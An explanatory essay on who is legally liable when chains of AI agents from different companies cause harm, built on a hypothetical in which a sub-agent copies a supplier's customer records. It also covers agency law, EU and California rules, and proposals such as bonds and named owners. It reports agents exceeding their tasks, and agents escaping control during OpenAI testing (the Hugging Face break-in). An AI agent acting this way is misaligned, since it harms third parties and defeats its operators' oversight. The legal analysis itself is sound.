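Agency law governs people who act for others, such as a broker who buys a house for a client. American courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes the rules but does not bind judges. Under its definition, two parties form an agency relationship when they agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

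Under Section 3.15, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do something the agent agreed to do for the principal. The subagent acts for both the agent and the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent.

Suppose people handled the whole errand instead of AI agents. The owner asks Ana to buy chairs, Ana passes the search to Bruno, and Bruno hires Carla, who carelessly recommends a fake shop. The owner can claim compensation from Ana, even though Ana never met Carla. Each delegation makes another person answerable without releasing anyone already in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues want the same rule for AI agents.

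Ana's best defence is that she agreed only to introduce the owner to people who buy chairs, not to buy them herself. Bruno would then be the owner's agent rather than Ana's subagent.

Section 3.15 also makes Ana responsible only to the principal. It gives the supplier, an outsider, no claim against her.

### When the agent is a program

Agency law does not treat a computer program as an agent. In a textbook on the subject, Kleinberger (2011) accepts organisations as agents but excludes machines and computer programs, "even when serving an intermediary function". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the commentary to the Restatement of Agency, which classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

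The companies behind the agents therefore have to fill the legal roles. A's provider replaces Ana, B's company replaces Bruno and C's seller replaces Carla. D has no role of its own because it is a tool of the seller whose agent started it. By the same reasoning, none of Anthropic's thousand agents was a subagent in the legal sense.

It is less clear who "uses" A. If A is the owner's tool, its choice of B counts as her own, so B's company works for her directly and A's provider is not responsible for that company. If A is the provider's tool, section 3.15 makes the provider responsible for everyone further down the chain. The terms of service will probably favour the first reading, because the provider writes them.

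The test for actual authority is also hard to apply here. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act. But nobody at A's provider read the owner's request, and A's beliefs have no legal weight. A court would have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood by "buy chairs for at most 2,000 euros", and whether that included hiring others.

The Restatement's commentary describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present", and Powell argues that the time has come to recognise autonomous systems as persons. He thinks the Restatement was written for simple programs that follow fixed instructions, not for systems that respond to events nobody anticipated. He also discusses an indirect route, in which a limited liability company with no human members acts on a program's decisions. State legislatures could close that route by amending their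 company laws.

Legal personhood would simplify the doctrine but wouldn't help either claimant much. If D were a legal person, the supplier could sue it, but D owns nothing. Suing a company with no members and no money would leave the supplier about as badly off as police who trace a payment to an anonymous shell company.

### What the shop owner can claim

Her simplest claim is for breach of contract against A's provider. She has a good case if the provider promised to buy what she asked for. If it promised only access to software that may make mistakes, she may have no case, unless consumer or contract law overrides those terms. She cannot sue C's seller for breach because she never made an agreement with it.

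Providers have a reason to promise little because they cannot anticipate how customers will use an agent and do not want a risk they can't measure, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Gabison and Xian would let contracts allocate much of the liability, but they argue that courts and legislators must first settle who is liable when a contract doesn't specify, because otherwise the parties don't know what they are bargaining over.

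A company that speaks to customers through software is unlikely to escape liability for what the software tells them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the case of Air Canada, which was held liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. That case involved one company and one chatbot, so there was no dispute about whose software it was.

The owner may also owe money to other people. Suppose A told B to spend at most 2,000 euros, B lost the limit, and B's company ordered chairs for 2,400 without mentioning the owner. If B's company was her agent, she is an undisclosed principal, because the seller did not know she existed. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement, she cannot rely on a private instruction that cut the agent's authority below what the seller would reasonably have assumed. She may have to pay the 2,400 and try to recover the extra 400 from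 A's provider.

Cancelling may not protect her either. Under section 3.10, withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.11, an outsider who reasonably believes the authority continues can still rely on it. If A never passed her cancellation on to B, an order that B placed an hour later could bind her.

### What the supplier can claim

The supplier has a contract with one person in the chain, the shop owner, through her account on its portal. If D got in with permission that came from her account, the portal's terms might make her responsible for everything done under it. She is also the easiest person to find, so she may be the first to receive a lawyer's letter, even if she had the least to do with the copying.

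To win a claim against a company, the supplier would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused its loss. Gabison and Xian discuss two forms that matter for delegation, negligent selection (choosing a delegate without reasonable checks) and negligent supervision (failing to monitor or control the delegate).

Gabison and Xian think that a human who chooses the first AI agent can be liable for negligent selection, but that an agent's own choice of further agents more likely raises a question of supervision. B's case is of the second kind, since nobody at B's company chose C. The supplier would ask why the company let its software hire sellers from a marketplace without rules about who they were or what data they could access. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk, so Gabison and Xian expect more for an agent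 that designs a public library and orders the materials than for one that books a holiday.

B's company could reply that it only asked for a list of chairs and that nobody could have foreseen the copying. The supplier would then need evidence of what B told C. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the harm itself when an accident would not normally happen without it, and Gabison and Xian think courts may do this for systems too opaque to explain.

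The supplier might prefer a claim that doesn't require proving carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls how the work is done, and B's company had no such control over C's seller, an independent business.

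C's seller controlled D, but D is not an employee because it is not a person. If a human clerk had copied the records while building a profile of chair suppliers, the seller would probably have been liable automatically. Because D copied them, the supplier may have to show that the seller itself was careless. Gabison and Xian assume that principals control their AI agents enough for vicarious liability to apply, which settles this point in the victim's favour without legal authority to support it.

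If several companies were at fault, the rule for dividing the loss matters a great deal. Suppose C's seller has vanished, and a court blames it for 50% of the 100,000-euro loss, B's company for 30%, and the supplier for 20% because the supplier left the records open to every account.

| Rule | B's company pays | The supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | 30,000 euros | 70,000 euros |
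| Joint and several liability | 80,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

Under joint and several liability, each company at fault owes the supplier the full recoverable damages, and the one that pays must seek reimbursement from the others. B's company, which hired C, therefore bears the risk that C's seller has disappeared. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use this rule when they cannot separate the causes of the harm, partly because it avoids a dispute between experts.

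### Faulty products and the European directive

In the United States, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against anyone in its supply chain, usually without proving negligence, Gabison and Xian explain. A service provider is normally liable only if it was negligent. Software has features of both products and services, and they think AI agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. Florida is testing the product view in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*.

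Delegation makes it harder to say what the product is. American law has a doctrine for component parts, such as a brake that one firm makes and another fits to a car. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that this doctrine assumes somebody chose the parts in advance. A's developer never specified B, and B's developer never specified C, so a court would have to decide whether a company "assembles" a product when its software picks the parts during the job.

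The European Union has settled part of this question. Its new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text extends that liability to software, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that another recital treats AI developers as manufacturers. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier, so the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

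Neither claimant is likely to benefit from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers only damage to natural persons, which excludes the supplier if it is a company. The shop owner is a natural person, but she lost money, and the directive covers only injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The customers whose records were copied are natural persons too, but D copied their data without destroying it.

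The directive would better fit a case in which someone asks an agent to tidy a home computer and a sub-agent erases the family photographs, because that is a loss of private data. It also makes the first agent's manufacturer liable for a defective component that the manufacturer integrated or allowed others to connect. A provider that lets its agent delegate to any other agent has arguably allowed the connection, though no court has yet applied the new text.

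The customers could instead claim compensation under the GDPR for unlawful processing of their data. Each company responsible for the same processing is liable to them for the full amount, and a company that pays it can recover the others' shares. The customers may well start with the supplier, because its careless settings exposed the records and they know where to find it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

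The EU AI Act regulates the companies that supply and use AI, and leaves compensation to other laws. Providers develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, while deployers use the systems in their professional work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, and build in logging and human oversight. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control.

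In the chairs example, the company that offers A is its provider, and the shop owner is its deployer because she is buying for her business. B's company is probably both the provider and the deployer of B. But the strictest duties apply to uses such as hiring staff or judging creditworthiness, and probably don't cover buying chairs. A breach could lead to a fine, which would go to the state, but the supplier might still be able to use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

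Srinivasan sees a gap in this scheme when an agent uses another provider's tool during a task. Model makers, system providers, deployers and tool providers all take part, but none sees the whole chain of decisions.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation. Recent incidents have widened the debate to include harm during testing, before a system is sold.

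### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). The law creates no new liability. The supplier would still have to prove a duty, a breach and a loss, and defendants may still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

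A company can also argue that others were at fault, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists among the defences that remain available. This defence matters more in a chain of agents than with a single agent. B's company could not blame B's autonomy for the copying, but it could blame C's seller for starting D with no limits. C's seller could then blame whoever trained D, and neither would have relied on an AI's autonomy as a defence.

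Srinivasan complains that the law does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. The law's wording seems to deny the defence to all of them, provided that each "used" the AI that caused the harm. It is unclear whether B's company "used" D, an agent it had never heard of.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI competed unfairly by deceiving the public about its safety, and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the community at large, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

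The suit rests on OpenAI's own decisions. Smalley reports allegations that the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A court could decide those claims without tracing which agent gave which order. Suing over what the operator did also avoids the question of whether a program can be an employee.

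OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, restore money people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000. Counting each person OpenAI misled would produce a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, the ordered changes could matter more than the penalties.

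The case will do little to clarify who is liable for the chairs, where no single company ran every agent. But it shows how hard it can be to get evidence, since the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Congress is considering more direct legal routes for victims. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft as of early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the SAFE AI Act covered the firm that trained D, the supplier would have a defendant it could identify. But the firm would be liable for harm caused by an agent it could neither monitor nor switch off, and it might stop releasing its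 models openly.

### Does harm from interaction leave a gap?

Neither Srinivasan nor Gabison and Xian cite a court ruling on harm caused by a chain of AI agents from different companies. Srinivasan wants legislators to act before such harm forces courts "to improvise", and Gabison and Xian reason from technical research and hypothetical cases. The disagreement about whether existing law is enough is therefore about predictions.

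The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to manage with the familiar tools of agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes. Desai and Riedl are also confident, but they look to engineering. They oppose applying agency law directly to software and instead use it as a list of problems to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority. An agent can act on an outside service only through the interface that the service offers, and they consider this control arguably stronger than the threat of punishing a human agent.

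The copied records partly support this argument. If the supplier's portal had blocked ordinary accounts from customer records, D could not have opened them, whatever C had asked for. But software limits work only if someone sets them correctly, so the argument is little help to a supplier that made a mistake and now wants to know who else must pay.

*Governing AI Agents*, by Noam Kolt, argues that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Gabison and Xian note that harm can also come from the way agents in a group interact. Holding only the coordinating agent's provider liable would give the makers of the other agents no reason to improve them.

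A better example of such harm than the chairs would be an outage caused by 300 procurement agents from 300 companies, all watching the supplier's prices. One price changes, every agent rechecks the whole catalogue in the same minute, and the portal fails for a day, even though each agent stayed within its limits and worked as designed. In the case of the chairs, one agent copied the records, and better logs would largely solve the problem of finding and proving who was behind it.

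A perfect record of that day would identify all 300 companies and show that none of them did anything wrong. A negligence claim would fail because each company took reasonable care, and a product liability claim would fail if no agent was defective. Joint and several liability wouldn't help, because it only makes parties who are already liable responsible for the full damages. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts might come to treat running groups of agents as a risky activity, like handling dynamite, and make careful operators pay for harm just as careless ones do.

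The law leaves many losses with the person who suffers them, so this one may not be a liability gap. Gabison and Xian draw on the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Here that might be the supplier, which could have limited total requests. If all 300 agents ran on one platform that could have staggered their visits, it might be the platform.

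Their analysis assumed systems of up to a few dozen agents, and they did not expect groups of a hundred or more to be widely used soon. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents and the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board at OpenAI show that this assumption no longer holds, at least inside large laboratories.

Srinivasan proposes that legislators require a log at every handover and a verifiable identity for each agent's developer, and then choose a rule for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. In the chairs case, that would be A's developer or B's, depending on which agent a court considered the coordinator, and that company would have to produce the evidence the supplier lacks. The presumption would not help with the 300 procurement agents, because nobody coordinated them.

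## Which arrangements would keep someone answerable?

Srinivasan's presumption would settle in advance which company must answer for a chain of agents. Other proposals have the same aim but use contracts, deposits, registers or a name on a form, and companies could adopt most of them without a new law.

It helps to compare arrangements by whether the injured party can find whoever is supposed to answer, whether that person or company can pay or lose something it values, such as a licence or a job, and whether it had a real chance to prevent the harm. In the chairs example, the shop owner is easy to find but could not have prevented the copying. C's seller could have prevented it but has vanished. B's company has an address and a bank account, and its software chose C.

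| Arrangement | What it requires | Someone to find | Someone who can pay | A chance to prevent the copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability firebreak at B | B's company covers everything downstream, or B stops and asks | B's company | If it stays solvent | Yes, by choosing sellers carefully |
| Recursive liability | Each company answers to its client for its own delegates | As far as the contracts reach | If each link stays solvent | Yes, at each link |
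| Signed reports | B vouches for C's work | B's company | No change | Only if the reports are true |
| Bond | C's seller deposits money before starting | Not necessarily | Up to the deposit | Yes, by C's seller |
| Insurance | An insurer covers the operator's liability | The insurer | Up to the policy limit | Only through the insurer's conditions |
| Registration | Operators put their names on a list | Yes, if the entries are true | No change | No |
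| Depth limit | Agents may pass work on only so many times | Fewer parties to trace | No change | Perhaps, if D never gets a credential |
| Named human owner | One person answers for each agent | Yes | Can lose a job, but can rarely pay | Only with the power to stop the agent |
| Review limit | Agents decide no more than people can check | The reviewer's employer | No change | Yes, if the reviewer sees the right thing |

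The firebreak comes closest to meeting all three requirements, and several of the others are most useful for repairing its weaknesses.

### Insure or ask

A liability firebreak, as Tomašev and colleagues define it, is a point fixed by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The liability is "non-transitive", which seems to mean that the operator can't escape it by blaming a subcontractor, though it could still try to recover its money from one. Irreversible actions need stricter firebreaks.

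Suppose the contract between A's provider and B's company puts a firebreak at B, so that before B hires C, B's company must decide whether to accept liability for losses C causes. Say B's company charges 40 euros for a search, and one in every 1,000 searches sent to an unknown seller ends with copied records and a loss of 100,000 euros. The average loss is 100 euros per search, more than the fee. If using a seller it knows well cuts the risk to one in 100,000, the average loss falls to 1 euro, and B's company can accept the liability and still make money.

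That result depends on whose losses the promise covers. The paper describes it as insurance for the user, here the shop owner, who stands to lose about 2,000 euros. At the same odds, a promise to her alone would cost B's company 2 euros per search, and B would keep hiring C. The firebreak would protect the supplier only if it included a term letting outsiders claim directly, or if a law had the same effect.

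Asking the owner for permission can leave her worse off. The question reaches her through A, and might read "May another agent gather information about sellers?" She can't judge C, but she may agree because she wants her chairs. B's company can then argue that she authorised whatever C did, which shifts the risk from a company that could have checked the seller to a customer who couldn't. A fairer question would tell her which data C could open and who would pay if something went wrong.

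Such questions would also need to be rare. Tomašev and colleagues want friction to depend on the stakes, so that routine steps go through without interruption while uncertain ones require a justification or a manual step.

### When one link is insolvent

Under recursive liability, each company answers to its client for the delegates it chose and then claims from them, so no company has to insure the whole chain. If C recommends a fraudulent shop and the owner loses 2,000 euros, she claims from A's provider, which claims from B's company, which claims from C's seller.

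| Who can't pay | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| C's seller | B's company |
| C's seller and B's company | A's provider |
| A's provider | The shop owner |

When the company at the far end of the chain becomes insolvent, the company that chose it bears the loss, which gives every company a reason to check that its delegates can pay. The arrangement is weakest in the last row, where the owner has no contract with B's company or C's seller, though both may have plenty of money. A right to claim against any company in the chain would close that gap, much as the FTC's rule lets a borrower raise a complaint against whoever holds the loan.

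A firebreak at B concentrates the same risk in B's company. If that company has promised to cover everything downstream and goes bankrupt, the promise is worth little, and A's provider, relying on that promise, may have stopped checking anything.

### When one link is dishonest

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent in a chain of contracts check the agent it delegates to. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, then B, rather than A, monitors C. B sends A a short, signed report on C's performance along with its own progress update. Their sample report records a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of GPU computing. When B delivers its final work, A checks both the work and whether B properly verified C's part.

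B's report could be accurate and still omit D, because C never mentioned it. B's company could also leave out something it knew, since it gets paid when the work passes. The signature would be valid in both cases. The paper proposes having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, but certification can miss whatever its scheme doesn't cover. The auditors at Rana Plaza followed a recognised scheme that did not cover the pillars.

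Signed reports are more useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose B signed a report that C had read only price pages, and the supplier's log shows that C's key opened the customer records. B's company has then made a false statement that it can't easily disown, which is a better basis for a claim than if B had reported nothing. But the statement could be shown to be false only because someone outside the chain held the log.

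### What a 500-euro bond deters

A bond provides money even if whoever posted it disappears. In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, the delegate puts a deposit in escrow before starting work, so that neither side can take it. The task counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching sum. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

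Suppose C's seller deposits 500 euros. This time D takes only some of the records, so the supplier loses 10,000 euros, and the seller can sell what it took for 1,000. Let p be the probability that someone detects the copying and proves it. Let r be the probability that the supplier then recovers the other 9,500 euros from the seller. The seller's expected loss is

p × (500 + r × 9,500)

| Chance of detection and proof | Seller loses only the deposit (r = 0) | Even chance of recovering the rest (r = 0.5) |
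|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 euros | 525 euros |
| 50% | 250 euros | 2,625 euros |
| 90% | 450 euros | 4,725 euros |

A seller who cares only about money will copy the records whenever the expected penalty is below 1,000 euros. The 500-euro deposit alone never deters this seller, even if detection is certain. Deterrence requires a good chance of both detecting the copying and recovering the rest of the penalty, so the supplier has to know who the seller is and be able to reach its assets.

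If nothing beyond the deposit could be recovered, the deposit would have to exceed the gain divided by p, the probability of detection, to deter the seller. That means more than 2,000 euros if detection is 50% likely and more than 10,000 if it is 10% likely. Few sellers would lock up 10,000 euros for a job that pays 40. Even the 500-euro bond would tie up half a million euros for a seller with 1,000 jobs still open to challenge, which favours large sellers.

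The design also leaves challenges to the client. B received a satisfactory list of chairs, so it has no reason to complain, and the supplier cannot claim the deposit. For errors found after the challenge period, the paper provides for a worse reputation score, which matters little to a seller that can open a new account. A marketplace could fix both problems by letting outsiders claim and holding deposits longer. Even then, a forfeited deposit would compensate the supplier but would not give it anyone to question.

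### Insurance

Insurance can cover much larger losses than a bond because many operators share them. If one job in 1,000 causes a 10,000-euro loss, the premium would be 10 euros per job plus the insurer's costs, and nobody would have to lock up 10,000 euros. An insurer is also easy to find and used to paying claims. Tomašev and colleagues treat insurance as a backstop for damage to people that other safeguards miss.

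An operator with full insurance loses less by being careless, so insurers usually make the customer bear part of each loss. They also tend to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might pay if D copied the records by mistake but not if C's seller had ordered the copying. An insurer could prevent some harm by refusing to cover operators that keep no logs or hire unidentified sellers. But it would first need an idea of how often chains go wrong, which the experiments so far don't provide.

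### Registers and shorter chains

Registration can help the supplier find someone answerable, but it provides no money. Launch Consulting, which advises companies on AI, recommends an internal register with a named human owner for every agent. It warns that anyone with a login can set up an agent in minutes, so a company has to keep looking for new ones.

Registering operators would be more manageable than registering agents, since there are far fewer operators and they change less often. The marketplace would verify the identity of C's seller once, and every agent the seller ran would carry a credential linked to the seller's registry entry. The rule would also have to make the seller answer for agents it didn't list, such as D, which it started elsewhere.

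A depth limit, which a credential can enforce with a counter, leaves fewer companies to trace. It doesn't limit how many agents each agent may start, so if A's work may go two hops further and each agent may start 50 others, A could still have 2,550 agents below it. C could also get around the limit by lending D its key, though the seller would gain nothing from this if it answered for everything done with the key.

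### The person whose name is on the form

Many companies would rather name a person as accountable. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group put this statement to a panel of 29 AI experts in September: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." 55% agreed and another 17% strongly agreed. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker a way of laundering blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents this way.

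The article about the panel recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that deployed it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because a company can name someone much more easily than it can make everyone involved share responsibility.

The main objection to a named owner is that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern, drawing on accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator takes the blame, protecting the technological system.

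In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* lists the candidates for blame as the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators who had allowed the testing. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found a milder form of this in interviews with 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors could overrule the software, and they answered for their own decisions. The bank staff had to explain loan decisions to customers, but an automated system made those decisions and the staff could not overrule it. One described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologize to them. Others knew of bankruptcies that followed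 medical bills or natural disasters, but had few ways to enter that information into the system.

Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain answerable for outcomes they no longer decide. In the management jobs, workers could depart from the system's recommendation but had to justify doing so, while following it required little explanation. A named owner may face the same pressure, and so have the formal power to overrule an agent but good reasons never to use it.

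The sample was small, and each role appeared mainly in one industry, so the study can't show whether the bank staff's difficulties came from the AI's role or from banking. SmarterArticles also describes a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić published in Harvard Business Review in July. They too found workers defending AI decisions they had not made. Having to explain the decisions tended to make workers go along with the AI, unless they could also learn from those conversations.

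Both studies looked at decisions inside one organisation. The owner of an agent that delegates would be in a worse position, because agents at other companies make some of the decisions.

Marketing agents as autonomous may further weaken accountability. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" hides the people who chose the agent's goals and permissions, and leaves low-level workers exposed to liability for its failures. Such marketing may also make errors harder to catch. In research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, cited in Memo Daily's *When The Machine Takes The Fall*, people caught 18% fewer errors when the same work was described as coming from an "AI employee".

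These findings count against holding the nearest employee answerable, but someone else could still be named. At B's company, that should be the manager who decided that B could hire from open marketplaces and who can reverse that decision. She would have the authority that the bank staff lacked. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* likewise treats who decides what an agent may do as the central question. The company should still pay, since it profits from B's work and the manager couldn't pay 100,000 euros herself.

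MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* argues against searching for a single culprit. It proposes "narrative responsibility", which means reconstructing how a failure happened and sharing ownership of it across teams. That could work well for an inquiry inside B's company, where several people probably contributed. It would serve the supplier poorly, because the supplier needs one company that can't pass the claim on to somebody else.

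### No more decisions than people can check

A named owner still needs time to review what they approve. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better tools and training can delay the point at which approval becomes a ritual but can't remove it. The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. In a survey reported by BCG (2025), 10% of companies let AI agents make decisions, and that share is expected to reach 35% within three years.

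One response is to limit the number of agents. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten and wants large swarms outlawed. He has co-written a book on agents, but the figure is his judgement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on how many workers one manager can supervise effectively, which finds that the number depends on the goal and the field. Anthropic's thousand agents are a good counterexample to a fixed limit, because a computer could check the proof they produced.

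That suggests limiting work to what people or software can verify. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can precisely check the outcome, and otherwise splitting it until each part can be checked that way. This works better for proofs and code than for the search for chairs. C's list could pass every check on prices and availability while D was copying records, so the checks would have to cover how the agents worked as well as what they delivered.

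Romanchuk and Bondar's alternative is to make someone answerable for a batch of decisions or a whole system, which changes what that person has to know. The reviewer who can properly check 5 changes an hour while agents produce 40 could check a random 5 and let the rest through. If 10% of changes share a fault, she has about a 41% chance of seeing it within an hour and about 98.5% within an eight-hour day. She could fairly answer for letting the system run. But any single harmful change has a one in eight chance of reaching her, so sampling would probably miss something like D's copying if it happened once.

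The overseer could reserve full attention for irreversible actions, the only ones Romanchuk and Bondar's argument covers, and sample the rest. The rules would need to specify this division. Tech Policy Press points out that oversight requirements that don't specify a level guarantee only that someone was watching, not that they were watching the right thing.

### Would the work go elsewhere?

Bonds, insurance and reviews cost money, so a seller that skips them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues expect this pressure in competitive markets, where agents may avoid expensive checks to win on price or speed. They also worry that poorer people could be left relying on unverified work. Cost pressure also means that strict rules in one country might push work to agents abroad or on private servers, leaving worse records than before. Bangladesh may have lost factories and jobs because of the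 reforms after Rana Plaza, which gives this last concern some support.

Their remedy is a safety floor, a set of checks that nobody may skip for certain tasks, such as financial transactions or handling health data. They would combine it with a minimum level of reliability for all users and a cheap service for low-stakes work, so that most people would have little reason to go elsewhere. But the floor would bind only sellers that a regulator can reach, and C's seller may not be one of them.

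Putting the duty on whoever hires the seller avoids this problem. Suppose C charges B's company 10 euros, and a registered, insured seller charges 30. If B's company bears none of the loss to outsiders, it will choose C. If it is liable for that loss, the earlier odds add 100 euros to the expected cost of using C and 1 euro to the expected cost of using the other seller. C then costs 110 euros and the other seller 31, even if no regulator ever finds C's seller.

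B's company could also move abroad, but the duty could then fall on A's provider, which has customers in Portugal and would have to think about whom it hires. If the person at the start of the chain also wants to stay hidden and runs every agent on private machines, none of these arrangements would reach them. Lighter rules wouldn't either, so this case is a reason for the supplier to lock its customer records, but not to ask less of B's company.
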